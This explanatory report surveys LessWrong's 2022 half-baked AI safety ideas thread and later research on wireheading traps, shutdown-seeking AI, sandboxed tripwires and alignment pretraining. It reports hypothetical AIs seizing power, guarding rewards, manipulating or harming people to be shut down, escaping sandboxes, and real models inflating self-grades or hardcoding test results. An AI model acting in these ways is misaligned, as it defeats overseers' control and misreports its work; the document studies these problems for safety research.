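# The "Half-baked AI Safety ideas thread" on LessWrong

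## How the thread began and what people posted in it

The *Half-baked AI Safety ideas thread* is a page on the web forum LessWrong where people post ideas about AI safety that they have not had time to think through. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue what people actually want. Aryeh Englander, a mathematician who studies the risks of advanced AI, opened the thread on 23 June 2022. About sixty comments followed, some a single line and others almost as long as an essay. The ideas in them range from designs for an AI's goals to the hope that UFOs will save humanity.

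LessWrong is a public forum on reasoning and AI risk. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the site shows the total in points. In most threads at the time, readers used a single vote to show both whether something was worth reading and whether they agreed with it. The site added a separate agreement vote to all new threads on 24 June 2022, the day after Englander's thread opened. Users could also keep rough notes in a personal space called Shortform, where Englander first meant to put the ideas. There is a similar thread with a broader scope on the EA Forum, the sister forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find ways to do the most good with limited money and time.

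Englander works on applied mathematics and AI at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, and on LessWrong describes a PhD project at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, on decisions and risk under extreme uncertainty. Both affiliations go back to at least 2022, when Englander listed them in *Potential Risks From Advanced AI*, the slides for a guest lecture. One part of the lecture, headed "Can't we just…", goes through simple proposals for controlling a powerful AI, such as an off-switch, limits on its abilities or other AIs to watch it, and the objections to them. Many of the comments in the thread fall into one of these categories, and Englander asked for them knowing how such ideas tend to fail.

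### From dumb questions to half-baked ideas

On 5 June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" there. The post is a long list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work a person can do, to kill everyone. Englander had questions about the list but was reluctant to ask them. Two days later Englander opened the *AGI Safety FAQ / all-dumb-questions-allowed thread* and gave four reasons for the reluctance: disliking conflict and the chance that Yudkowsky or somebody else would start yelling; finding strong personalities, including Yudkowsky's, intimidating; being afraid of looking uninformed; and lacking the time and energy for the amount of homework the forum seemed to expect before any question.

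The rules of that thread addressed those reasons. People could ask a question without first looking for an answer, and nobody was to berate them for it. The FAQ format let people ask without revealing whether the question was their own. Englander considered banning downvotes on questions, but instead urged readers to "think very carefully before downvoting any questions".

More than 500 comments came in. A machine-learning engineer in their late thirties, with children to support, asked how to help without restarting their career. Someone else asked why people assume that an AGI would maximise a utility function, which is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action. Humans and governments do not seem to work that way. One commenter answered that engineers build all learning systems around a quantity to maximise or minimise. Another replied that this describes training, and that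 a finished system need not behave like a maximiser. The same point applies to the ideas thread, where many of the designs assume a utility function.

The suggestion to collect ideas as well as questions came out of an argument in the comments on a reply to Yudkowsky by Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. Commenters were debating why so few others had disagreed with Yudkowsky in public. A mathematics graduate student moving into alignment research admitted to keeping a written list of disagreements private, partly for fear of looking like a self-impressed newcomer. Others blamed Yudkowsky's condescension. One person then suggested a thread for dumb solutions, like the earlier one for dumb questions. This is very probably the suggestion that Englander credits to "Zvi", the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. One commenter refused to call good-faith thinking dumb. Another answered that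 people who already think their ideas are rubbish will only share them where rubbish is explicitly welcome. Englander's title uses the milder word "half-baked".

The EA Forum version went up on 23 June at 16:05 UTC and the LessWrong version six minutes later. Englander explained that he kept having ideas but lacked the time to develop them, so his choice was to "post something half-baked, or to not post at all". If an idea had merit, someone else might take it up. The lecture slides had gone online unpolished for much the same reason. The thread's one rule was to post ideas in separate comments unless they were closely related, so that people could consider each one by itself.

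On the EA Forum, the *Half-baked ideas thread (EA / AI Safety)* was also open to ideas for other good causes. One commenter broke the rule with a long list that included buying a hotel in Berkeley for effective altruists and finding cheap ways to kill wild-caught fish more quickly. Another suggested charging companies a taxable "wage" for their robots, but had no time to research the idea. A reply helpfully pointed out that economists already study taxes on automation, and linked a paper.

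Neither version scored especially high. By 23 August 2026 the LessWrong post had 65 points and the EA Forum post had 21, according to the list of linking pages on the *AGI Safety FAQ / all-dumb-questions-allowed thread*. Other LessWrong posts from the same day scored between one point and more than 150. An older copy of the LessWrong thread has 61 comments and a later count gives 63, probably because people kept adding to it.

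LessWrong had used this format before. *Crazy Ideas Thread, Aug. 2015* (2015) had the same rule of one idea per comment, plus a request that readers vote mainly on originality. In an even older thread, *The ideas you're not ready to post*, people could check whether an idea had an audience before writing it up. One commenter there asked whether anyone would read a very long piece on control theory, the branch of engineering. Englander narrowed the subject to AI safety and tied the invitation to a worry that newcomers were keeping quiet.

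### Ideas about goals and rewards

The largest group of comments in the *Half-baked AI Safety ideas thread* deals with what an AI should try to achieve. Behind many of them stands a stock example, the paperclip maximiser: an AI with the sole goal of making paperclips, which turns the whole planet, people included, into paperclips. One commenter proposed to give such an AI a second goal, to be predictable to its human overseers, and to set its utility to the lower of the two scores:

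$$U = \min(U_{\text{paperclips}},\; U_{\text{predictability}})$$

Because the AI's score is the minimum of its paperclip and predictability scores, making more paperclips doesn't raise it once predictability is the lower of the two. If the designers added the scores instead, the AI could offset any amount of baffling behaviour with more paperclips. The commenter also noted a flaw in the plan, which is that if the overseers expect the AI to try to take over the world, then trying to do so is predictable. The proposer called the idea "quarter baked".

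Another proposal was a wireheading trap. An AI wireheads when it gets its reward through a shortcut, such as altering the reward signal, instead of doing its task. Designers would plant such a shortcut to stop the AI once it becomes dangerously capable.

The longest exchange began with a one-sentence proposal that an AI's utility function, if it has one, should apply to actions and not to states of the world. An AI that values a state of the world, such as a full warehouse, has reason to defend that state against anyone who might disturb it, and to stay switched on so that it can. If it values actions, its designers can assign a high value to shutting down, and the AI need not care what happens to the warehouse afterwards. A second commenter took this to mean a factory AI that stops when people walk in and is not penalized for the missed production. The proposer replied that this was a different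 idea, and that the aim was an AI that cares about the future only through what people alive now would want it to do if they knew what it knows.

The second commenter asked how anyone could write that as code, when human preferences are incoherent and people have no settled view on situations they have never met. The proposer suggested training a neural network until it learned the relevant concepts, using some tool to find where in the network those concepts sit, and having ordinary software consult them to make plans. While writing this out, the proposer noticed two faults. Software that picks the best-rated plan from many will tend to pick one it has rated too highly, and the error gets worse the harder it searches. It may also find bizarre plans that score very highly on the network's flawed version of "what humans want" but that no human would want. Both are serious objections to a large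 family of alignment schemes, and the proposer knew of no full solution to either.

A commenter who works with old computer chips and low-precision numbers offered a rougher idea, which was to give an AI arithmetic so coarse that very small numbers round to zero. Many stories of AI disaster, the commenter observed, require the AI to care about tiny probabilities. For example, an AI that must collect ten stamps buys twenty and locks them in two vaults. It should then go to sleep, but it stays awake because an asteroid might hit both vaults. In the commenter's takeover example, doing its job brings the AI an expected 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 points. An attempt to seize the government ends in the AI's destruction 99 times in 100, for no points, and otherwise brings a huge reward R, so the attempt is worth 0.01 × R. The coup is the better choice if R is above 99,000. But if the AI's arithmetic rounds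 0.01 to zero, the coup is worth nothing, however large R is.

The sums are right, but rounding protects people only while a coup would probably fail. The AI to worry about is one with, say, a 60 per cent chance of winning, and rounding would not reduce that chance to zero. Coarse arithmetic would also make a system ignore small risks that people want it to take seriously, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal accident. The commenter had thought of writing a toy model to test the idea.

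### Limits, checks and tests

A second group of proposals would keep the AI small or ignorant rather than change its goals. Under the heading "Sparseness", one person argued for the smallest system that does its job acceptably. It would have no spare capacity for deception, provided that training never rewarded deception, and the argument depends mostly on that condition. Another called for "mentally impoverished" AGI, reasoning that a healthy five-year-old has general intelligence without deep knowledge, so general intelligence does not require deep knowledge. Engineers should therefore build an AGI without deep knowledge, even if this takes 100,000 years and the usual route takes 20. The first inference holds, but five-year-olds learn, and an ignorant AGI with access to a library might not stay ignorant for long. In the lecture, Englander had raised a practical objection to limits of this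 kind, which is that there is a strong economic incentive to deploy more capable models. A third commenter proposed filling the training data with discredited science, such as phlogiston and miasma, and removing every mention of the internet.

Other people took a powerful AI as given and looked for ways to check its work. One wanted an AGI to write narrow, readable programs, or "generators", instead of answering questions directly. Another comment describes a "council" of AGIs that cannot communicate. A first AGI helps write the code for the rest, and each works on a different principle: one predicts what clever people would conclude after long work, another constructs formal proofs, and a third learns through debate. The operators ask all of them the same question and compare the answers. Agreement would be good evidence if the AGIs were independent, but a flaw that the first AGI slipped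 into all the others would also make them agree. A simpler check would have a system predict the results of its own actions and shut down when the real results differ too much from the prediction.

One commenter proposed testing an AI's character with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In repeated games, fear of retaliation can keep players cooperating, but that fear is gone in the last round. The commenter would play many rounds with an AI, tell it that the next round is the last, and then carry on playing anyway. If the AI defected only when it believed nothing could follow, that would suggest it had cooperated earlier out of fear of retaliation. The test's weakness is that an AI that suspects a lie will cooperate in the supposed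 last round too. Another proposal would make use of such suspicion by having humanity commit to running, after it solves alignment, many simulations of early AGI systems, so that a real early AGI could never be sure it was not in one.

One commenter suggested that researchers first build an AI that can work out what a cat wants and that cares about providing it, since human values are hard to specify and a cat's are presumably simpler. The commenter had learned from body language alone that their cat drinks only from the tap, likes to play fetch, and finishes drinking sooner when given privacy. Someone jokingly replied that the universe would end up full of happy cats.

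### Slogans, protests and UFOs

Some of the proposals were not technical. One commenter wanted to spread the thought that every second by which an AI catastrophe is delayed gives humanity 245 years, hoping that it would make a few AI researchers hesitate. The figure is correct for the world population given in the comment, 7.75 billion, because each second of delay gives 7.75 billion seconds of human life and a year has about 31.6 million seconds. A day of delay gives 21 million years.

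Someone objected that 150,000 people die every day, and that each of them misses a future in which AI has made death optional. The first commenter was counting the years of life that a day's delay would add if AGI kills everyone, while the second was considering the lives that would be lost to the delay if AGI goes well. Dividing 21 million years by 150,000 deaths gives about 140 years per person. If the two futures are equally likely, a day's delay is a net gain only if each of those people would have gained less than 140 years of extra life without it. Neither commenter included the most common reason for wanting a delay, which is that the extra time might improve the odds of AGI going well.

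One contributor also raised the idea of peaceful protest against the race to AGI, and someone asked whether protest would have stopped the Manhattan Project. Another contributor thought it safest to speed up AI research, reasoning that premature attempts would fail and reveal the dangers while they were still easy to contain.

Some of the ideas may have been jokes. One person reasoned that if the pessimists are right, the best hope is that some UFOs are alien craft. Such aliens could presumably enclose whole stars to collect their energy but have chosen not to, so they may like the universe in its natural state and may stop a paperclip maximiser from spreading through it. Another comment, which its writer called "semi tongue-in-cheek", suggested that an AI might keep some humans around for repairs if there is even a 2 per cent chance that a solar storm will knock out the power grid before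 the AI can leave the planet.

A few contributions were posted years after the rest. One person recommends that people wean themselves off chatbots, and mentions having switched between Claude and ChatGPT several times a day; neither was available to the public in June 2022. Another is nostalgic for GPT-2 and GPT-3 as "base models", which have only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. This person suggests training a base model to stop whenever it is about to produce something dangerous. An earlier commenter wanted to add examples of love and kindness, billions of words in total, to pretraining.

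Researchers have since run experiments much like some of these proposals, but they may not have taken the ideas from the thread. Several of the ideas were already circulating. For example, a reply to the proposal for a system that shuts down when its predictions fail links to work by the AI company DeepMind on recognising unfamiliar inputs. This report calls later work a "documented follow-up" if it cites the thread or comes from the commenter who proposed the idea, and a "resemblance" if it is close to an idea in the thread but there is no evidence that it came from there.

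## The wireheading trap: a reward meant to stop a dangerous AI

Designers normally treat wireheading as a failure, because an AI that can set its own score to the maximum has no further reason to do its job. "Wireheading traps", a comment in the *Half-baked AI Safety ideas thread*, proposes using this failure as a safeguard. The designers would choose some pointless action and make it worth vastly more to the AI than anything else it could do. The action would have to be very hard for an AI below a certain level of capability and very easy for one above it, and it should have little other effect on the world.

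The commenter's example is carving "Bill is a poo poo head" into Mount Everest in letters ten metres high. An AI that cannot affect the physical world is unlikely to manage this. An AI with nanotechnology could do it easily, and would then have no reason to bother with humanity. The commenter therefore said that such an AI "fails closed", an engineering term for a device that shuts when something goes wrong, like a gas valve that closes in a power cut. Here the failure is that the AI becomes too capable, and that capability lets it reach the reward and stop.

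Someone replied with a toy model. An AI collects stamps or makes paperclips, and a computer next to it tracks its reward and has no password. When the AI becomes too smart, it breaks in and gives itself infinite reward. It also changes a clock so that it believes infinite time has passed and it has no future reward to lose. No action can beat infinite reward, so the AI does nothing more, "sorta like a heroin overdose".

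These two versions need different kinds of AI. The Everest version works if the designers can write the carving into the AI's utility function. The toy model works only on an AI whose utility depends on the number on the reward computer. An AI whose utility depends on actual stamps would gain nothing by changing the number. Researchers already disagreed about whether very capable machines would wirehead at all. Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* surveyed the literature and concluded that the problem of wireheading in rational, self-improving machines above a certain capacity was still unsolved.

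### How much the trap should pay

The commenter who proposed the trap saw that a very attractive one would distract a weak AI, which would waste its time on futile attempts. Some invented numbers show how bad this gets. Suppose that a day of ordinary work pays the AI 10 points and the trap pays 10,000, and that a day spent on the trap is a day without work. If the AI's chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth 10,000 × *p*. The AI will try as soon as this exceeds 10, which happens when *p* passes 0.1 per cent. In general, if work pays *w* and the trap pays *T*, the AI starts trying at

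$$p^* = \frac{w}{T}$$

An AI with a one-in-500 chance of carving up Everest is no threat to anybody, but it has already stopped working.

The designers could cut the trap's reward to 20 points, so that the AI waits until it has a 50 per cent chance of success. But then any harmful plan with an expected reward above 20 beats the trap, even for an AI that is certain to succeed at the carving. If seizing a government has a one-in-ten chance of earning 1,000 points, its expected reward is 100. To beat a plan worth 1,000, the trap must offer more than 1,000, and then the AI starts trying at a chance below 1 per cent. An infinite reward, as in the toy model, lowers that threshold to zero.

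This would not matter if the AI's chance of success jumped from almost nothing to near certainty exactly when it became dangerous. The requirement of "very hard below, very easy above" calls for such a jump, which would be difficult to find in any task. The Everest task probably doesn't have one, because an AI with money and persuasive skill could hire climbers with chisels, and its chances would improve gradually as it got better at making money and persuading people.

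One commenter in the thread proposed a fix in which the part of the AI that evaluates actions ignores the trap until it is easy to fall into. The AI would also have to believe that it will ignore the trap forever. The commenter did not know how to make an AI hold this false belief reliably. Without it, the AI would work to keep its future self away from the trap, because the trap is worth nothing by its present standards and falling in would end all of its current plans. That would be worse than having no fix.

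### Guarding the reward

The other main objection is that the AI might still be dangerous after it gets its reward. If it cares about how long the letters stay on Everest, or how long its score stays at infinity, humans are a threat, since someone could, for example, climb up and erase the writing. The person who proposed the trap worried that the AI might wipe people out to prevent even unlikely interference. Two others in the thread raised similar concerns about an AI that plans for the long term.

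The author suggested making the AI myopic, so that it does not care what happens after it has wireheaded, but added that this has its own problems. Another commenter suggested applying the AI's utility function to actions, as in the warehouse example, so that the AI would get its points for carving the letters and then shutting itself down.

A third commenter left out the mountain. The AI would have a command, made as easy to use as possible, that overwrites its reward and then shuts the AI down. During training, the designers would adjust the AI's network using the true reward, not the overwritten one, so that training did not teach every AI to give the command immediately. Only an AI that had come to value the reward signal itself would use it. The plan therefore protects people from only one kind of misaligned AI, since an AI whose goal is to tile the planet with paperclips would leave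 the command alone. The commenter also worried that the AI might insist on the plan most likely to succeed instead of accepting a good one. Quantilising, in which an AI picks at random from among its better plans, might help with that.

Alexey Turchin had met the same objection a year earlier. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) collects more than fifty ways to confine an AI and arranges them in layers, like the defences of a nuclear power plant. The "wireheading bomb" belongs to the last layer, for an AI that has already escaped. In one version, the AI's reward function sits openly in its source code, so an AI that accesses the code to improve itself can also set its reward to the maximum, and then it stops. In the other, the reward function is in a cryptographically sealed box, and humans keep secret strings of numbers that produce the maximum reward. The AI would want to read one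 of these strings, and would stop once it did.

Turchin feared that the AI would become obsessed with finding the strings. The researcher Stuart Armstrong added in a personal message that the AI could build other AIs to protect it while it enjoyed its infinite reward. It might also guess that the strings existed and behave badly enough to force humans to use them. The paper predates the thread, and nothing shows that whoever proposed the Everest trap had read it. Humans can release Turchin's strings whenever they like, while triggering the Everest trap depends on the AI's own ability.

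People kept reinventing the trap. In a later LessWrong question thread, someone asked whether anyone had considered giving a robot a weakness that it could use to wirehead itself if it escaped. Ideally, the robot would do this as fast as possible and feel no need to maintain the state afterwards. Replies pointed to "honeypots", which are baits for catching a misbehaving system, and to corrigibility, which means letting people correct an AI or switch it off. Someone fairly pointed out that a corrigible AI would make the idea unnecessary, but that this was no argument against it.

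The documented follow-up is a 2026 EA Forum post, which names both Turchin's bomb and the thread's wireheading trap as earlier work. The proposal uses no planted trap, because an AI might recognise and avoid one. Instead, a capable AI would work out for itself that a simulation under its own control gives utility faster and more reliably than the outside world. It would then go through "temporal decoupling", collapsing all future utility into the present and losing any notion of what comes next. Without a next moment, it could not plan and would have no future self to protect. Its operators could tell that this had happened because it would stop responding to inputs.

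That is a more elaborate version of the clock in the toy model, and the author admits where it fails. Ordinary computers have a clock register but no experience of time, and corrupting the register just crashes the machine. Making the AI value the future less leaves it running as before. Having it treat each clock tick as a thousand years makes things worse, because every tick is then worth a millennium of protection. The AI is still left in a loop of high reward that it has every reason to defend, and the author concedes that the self-protection objection stands. The proposed test for containment is also weak. The author argues that an AI cannot fake the state without planning, but the operators see only silence, and an AI that is still planning can stay silent too.

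### Shutdown as the reward

If the trouble is guarding the reward, shutdown itself could be the reward. In May 2023 a LessWrong post, *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, suggested building an AI whose ultimate goal is to shut down and which does its assigned task only as a means to that end. The name comes from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, in which a Meeseeks appears, does one job and gratefully vanishes. In 2026, *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment*, on the blog Slime Mold Time Mold, arrived at the same idea and used the same cartoon to explain it.

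The fullest defence of this idea is *Shutdown-seeking AI*, by the philosophers Goldstein and Robinson (2024). They combine a goal of shutting down with what they call an unfriendly environment, which keeps the AI from shutting down too soon. For example, designers who fear hacking could lock the shutdown button in a safe that can be opened only by cracking a cryptographic code. The AI can earn access to the safe by doing useful tasks. If it learns to hack, it will open the safe and press the button instead of using that skill on people.

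This handles the problem of setting the reward's size much better than the Everest trap does, because work and hacking now lead to the same reward. If doing its tasks gets the AI shut down 90 per cent of the time, it will attack the lock only when its chance of success is above 90 per cent. That holds however highly it values shutdown, so the designers no longer need to find a reward that is both large enough and small enough.

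Making shutdown the AI's goal also helps with the problem of an AI guarding its reward. Goldstein and Robinson describe an AI whose goal is to make at least a thousand paperclips. It makes a million and is 99.999 per cent sure that it has succeeded, but it can always become a little surer by counting again or making more, so it keeps using up resources until it is competing with humans. They call this entrenchment. An AI that has shut down cannot entrench. Nor can a running AI wrongly believe that it has shut down, since anything that is thinking can tell that it still exists.

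A reader of the draft on LessWrong suggested that an AI that wants to be off permanently might disempower humanity before pressing the button, so that nobody could revive it. Goldstein and Robinson answer that an attempt to seize power gives people a chance to block it, so pressing the button is more reliable. This is convincing for an AI that might lose, but much less so for one that would almost certainly win, which is the kind the tripwire is meant to stop.

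A bigger difficulty is that the AI could get itself shut down by means other than work or hacking. Nate Soares and colleagues argued in 2015 that an AI of this kind would manipulate people into switching it off. Readers of the draft said more bluntly that its surest route to shutdown is to do something extremely nasty, such as arranging to kill thousands of people. Goldstein and Robinson treat this as a problem of designing the environment. If an AI that should draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures in order to get switched off, its designers can start again with a version that gains less from doing so. They might, for instance, slow it down until it can barely act instead of shutting it down fully. But starting again is a poor remedy if the first attempt kills thousands of people.

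One reader thought humans should commit to giving in immediately to any plausible threat from such an AI, since they would lose only its services. Another replied that shutdown punishes an AI that wants staples for making threats, but rewards an AI that wants to be shut down. Such an AI might also carry out the harm instead of only threatening it. The proposal therefore depends on whether honest work can be made the easiest way to get switched off. It probably can for small tasks, but causing a disaster may well be easier than doing something as hard as automating alignment research.

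It is also unclear what the AI would have to shut down, because programs can copy and modify themselves. A shutdown-seeking AI that does not count its copies as itself could leave them running. One that does count them might try to destroy every copy, and Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that this could lead it to try to destroy the whole world.

Several LessWrong readers told the two philosophers that people had proposed all this before but had no links to hand, and one participant complained about it at length. The wireheading trap, with its reply about carving the letters and then shutting down, had been on the same site since the previous year. The ideas are similar, but the published paper does not cite the trap, so there is no documented link between them.

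In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) builds on Goldstein and Robinson and tries to sharpen the capability threshold. The AI sits inside two nested sandboxes, or sealed computing environments. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability gives the AI a quick way out, and a shutdown button sits just outside it. If the worry is unrestricted web access, a single visit to a particular website triggers shutdown. If the worry is manipulation, the exit could be a set of puzzles about what other people are thinking, which are easier to solve than manipulating a real person. This is a better gauge of danger than Everest because designers can match each exit to a particular ability, though they still have to think of every dangerous ability in advance.

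In one variant, the AI's primary goal is shutdown, and it does useful work only if it fails to achieve that. This brings back the earlier problem, because by the arithmetic above, an AI that always puts shutdown first should keep trying to escape as long as it sees any chance. Conitzer also offers a version that avoids this, in which the AI earns shutdown by working. Both versions raise other worries. An AI that cannot yet reach the button may gather power in order to reach it. If it does shut down, its owners may strengthen the inner sandbox and switch it on again, which defeats the purpose of the valve. And people may come to depend on an AI that works well for years and then one day escapes and shuts down.

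### Do language models take the reward?

All versions of the trap assume that an AI will take a shortcut to reward when it can. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tested this assumption on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic and summarised news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds. In the control condition, a model's reward was its true score on the task. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect its reward. In the third, the model's reward was the grade it gave itself.

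A model in the third condition can give itself a perfect 1 whatever it writes. If its summaries deserve about 0.2, grading them truthfully earns it 0.8 less in every round, so training should push it towards inflating its grades. When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its true score stayed at about 0.05, against about 0.20 in the control condition. The gap between grade and true score was about 0.92 on summaries and only 0.20 on film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer. Some of the gap on summaries was overconfidence, because it was still about 0.55 when the grades had no effect.

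The experiment supports the assumption that models will learn to take an easy reward, but it does not test the rest of the trap. The shortcut was available to weak models from the first round, whereas a trap must stay out of reach until a model is dangerous. The models also had no way to defend their reward. Mistral kept scoring 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so taking the easy reward does not necessarily stop a model from continuing its task.

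Larger models behave similarly. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that current AIs routinely cheat to score well on tasks, for example by writing the expected test results into their code. Redwood's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving such an AI what it wants from the start, for as long as nobody catches it misbehaving. A commenter in the half-baked thread had suggested a similar idea called "Glutted AI", in which the AI automatically receives almost the maximum utility, so that it has little to gain from extreme plans.

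Under Redwood Research's scheme, the payment might be worth 99 per cent of the best outcome the AI could hope for. If the AI is 90 per cent sure that its developers will keep paying, it should attempt a takeover only if it has more than about an 89 per cent chance of success. Unlike the Everest trap, this gives a weak AI a reason to behave now. The scheme fails against an AI that is confident of winning, and against one that also wants something no payment can satisfy. *Can the AI be satisfied*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that a person with enough oxygen still wants other things, and that a limited desire combined with an unlimited one is still unlimited.

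Developers would also need to find out what an AI wants, which Redwood Research considers the biggest obstacle currently. When the post's author tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences. In one of two runs, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to the charity GiveDirectly, plus $5 for completing the task, which the author paid.

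## Three ideas that resemble later experiments

Three proposals in the *Half-baked AI Safety ideas thread* closely resemble experiments that researchers have since run. The proposals were to fill an AI's training data with kindness, to keep knowledge out of it, and to have an AGI write programs that people can check. None of the experiments is documented as a follow-up to the thread.

### Billions of words about kindness

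One commenter wanted to align AI by "brute force", adding billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of examples of love and kindness to the training data. Most of humanity would contribute essays and comments, and later video. Someone asked what reward the AI would be training on, and warned that a careless choice might produce a "hugging humans maximizer", which might force people to hug or replace them with server farms simulating quadrillions of hugging humans. The reply was to ask whether a reward was needed at all, if training just adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The answer was that training needs some reward or loss function, because otherwise there is no way to determine which weights to adjust.

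Both sides were partly right. Pretraining does have a loss, which is a number that training tries to make as small as possible, but it does not reward kind acts. For each token in the training text, it is

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the text reads "She ran to her brother and gave him a hug". If the model gave "hug" a probability of 0.5 at that point, the loss is 0.69. If it gave "hug" only 0.01, the loss is 4.6, and training adjusts the weights to make "hug" more likely after words like these. Nothing in the formula counts hugs in the world, and the model takes no actions in the world during pretraining. A hug maximiser could arise only if training happened to produce a network with a goal of its own.

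The formula also shows the proposal's weakness. If another sentence in the data ends with "gave him a shove", the model lowers its loss by predicting "shove". A good predictor has to predict both kind and cruel people accurately, so adding kind text makes a model better at predicting kind passages but doesn't necessarily make it kind. For the proposal to work, the added text would have to change what the model predicts when the character speaking is the AI itself.

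Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text can do that. They compared language models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they added documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and does the right thing. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the data, or 5.5 billion tokens, so the commenter's "billions" was the right order of magnitude. However, other AI models wrote them, rather than the majority of humanity. For a third model, they added documents about AIs that choose badly, and for a fourth, they removed most discussion of AI.

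They then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The added documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers left the other 1,503 out of the documents to see whether the effect would spread to them. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

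| Training data | Scenarios covered by the documents | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing discussion of AI. This may be because many of the added documents show an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it, while a model trained on almost no text about AI has no such example.

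Developers normally follow pretraining with post-training, which uses example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. After the same post-training, and when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model with the good examples. Adding the documents only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining worked nearly as well. The added documents lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

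After post-training, the model trained from the start on examples of badly behaved AIs chose the bad action only 21 per cent of the time, less often than the ordinary model did. When the researchers added the bad examples late in training instead, the figure was about 42 per cent. Models evidently do not just imitate their data, and Tice and colleagues say that nobody yet understands these dynamics well.

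None of this tests love and kindness as such. The closest match to the comment is a smaller experiment with fiction. The researchers rewrote out-of-copyright stories to include a kind AI, such as a happy and steadfast AI companion for Huckleberry Finn. They also tried 28,872 stories about a virtuous character, often not the protagonist. Both sets worked much less well than the documents about high-stakes choices.

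One possible reason is that most of the words in the stories go to plot and scenery. Another is that the high-stakes documents closely resemble the test questions. If so, the impressive figures partly reflect how well the researchers matched the training text to the test. Testing on held-back questions only partly addresses this concern, because those questions are also two-option dilemmas about AI safety. The added documents had little effect on traits such as agreeableness on a standard personality test. The models seem to have learned the fairly narrow skill of answering dilemmas from the AI safety literature as a well-behaved AI would.

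Tice and colleagues credit essays by four other writers with inspiring the work. Choosing training text because it looks kind would not be enough, since *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Keeping an AI ignorant

The commenter uses the five-year-old to argue for a "mentally impoverished" AGI, assuming that if a child can be intelligent without deep knowledge, a machine can be too, because it should not matter whether a mind runs on cells or silicon. The argument also depends on the commenter's claim that an AGI that knows little would be much less dangerous than one that knows a lot.

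The commenter's comparison with a child doesn't show that engineers could build an intelligent but ignorant machine. If it makes no difference what a brain is made of, a machine that works like a child's brain could be both. But evolution shaped that brain over hundreds of millions of years, and engineers have no equivalent to start from. Language models got their general abilities from training on enormous amounts of text, and it isn't clear how to get those abilities without most of the knowledge.

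The claim about danger assumes that a five-year-old is less dangerous than an adult Einstein mainly because the child knows less, which the commenter calls "arguable". On that assumption, a child who knew how to build a weapon would be as dangerous as an Einstein with the same knowledge. In practice, a child with instructions would probably lose interest and have trouble buying the parts. The commenter avoids this objection by counting physical know-how as knowledge and defining knowledge as something like complete, accessible understanding. But then "knowledge" covers most of what people ordinarily call ability, and an AGI without it would not be very useful.

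A narrower proposal was to falsify or remove parts of the training data. The commenter suggested teaching the AI discredited science, hiding the internet from it, and writing all the code in its training data in an invented programming language that nobody uses. The AI could then program, but its programs would not run on anyone else's computers.

Researchers have tried both removal and falsification. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning a hazardous area of biology. They were mainly concerned with models that anyone can download and retrain. They used a list of technical keywords to flag about 8 per cent of the training documents, then a small language model to judge which of those dealt with the hazardous subject. This checking took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. In a stricter version, they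 removed everything the keywords had flagged. The models were the same size as in the kindness experiment, and Tice and colleagues reused the unfiltered one as their ordinary model.

The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of a test of the hazardous subject, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with other safeguards, which a few hundred steps usually undo. The filtered models had never properly learned the material, while most other safeguards train a model to withhold something it has already learned, so a little retraining brings it out again.

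This is good evidence that developers can withhold a particular subject, but not that they can make a model generally ignorant, because the filtered models still trained on nearly everything else. The worry about an ignorant AGI with access to a library also turned out to be justified. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer to a question, the models used it and did well.

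Another safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of the subject, did stop models from using the passage. But no defence the researchers tried survived retraining and a helpful passage together. They also point out that a company that keeps its model on its own computers could use the weakness to give trusted researchers access to the hazardous documents and deny it to everyone else. An AGI with free access to the web, however, could look up the missing facts. It might also work them out from neighbouring subjects, which small models cannot do well enough to test.

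Falsification did worse. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two false versions of texts on the hazardous subject, one with errors too subtle for a non-expert to notice, and one that changed the texts drastically and repeatedly brought in high-school biology. Mixing these texts into the last phase of pretraining gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous subject.

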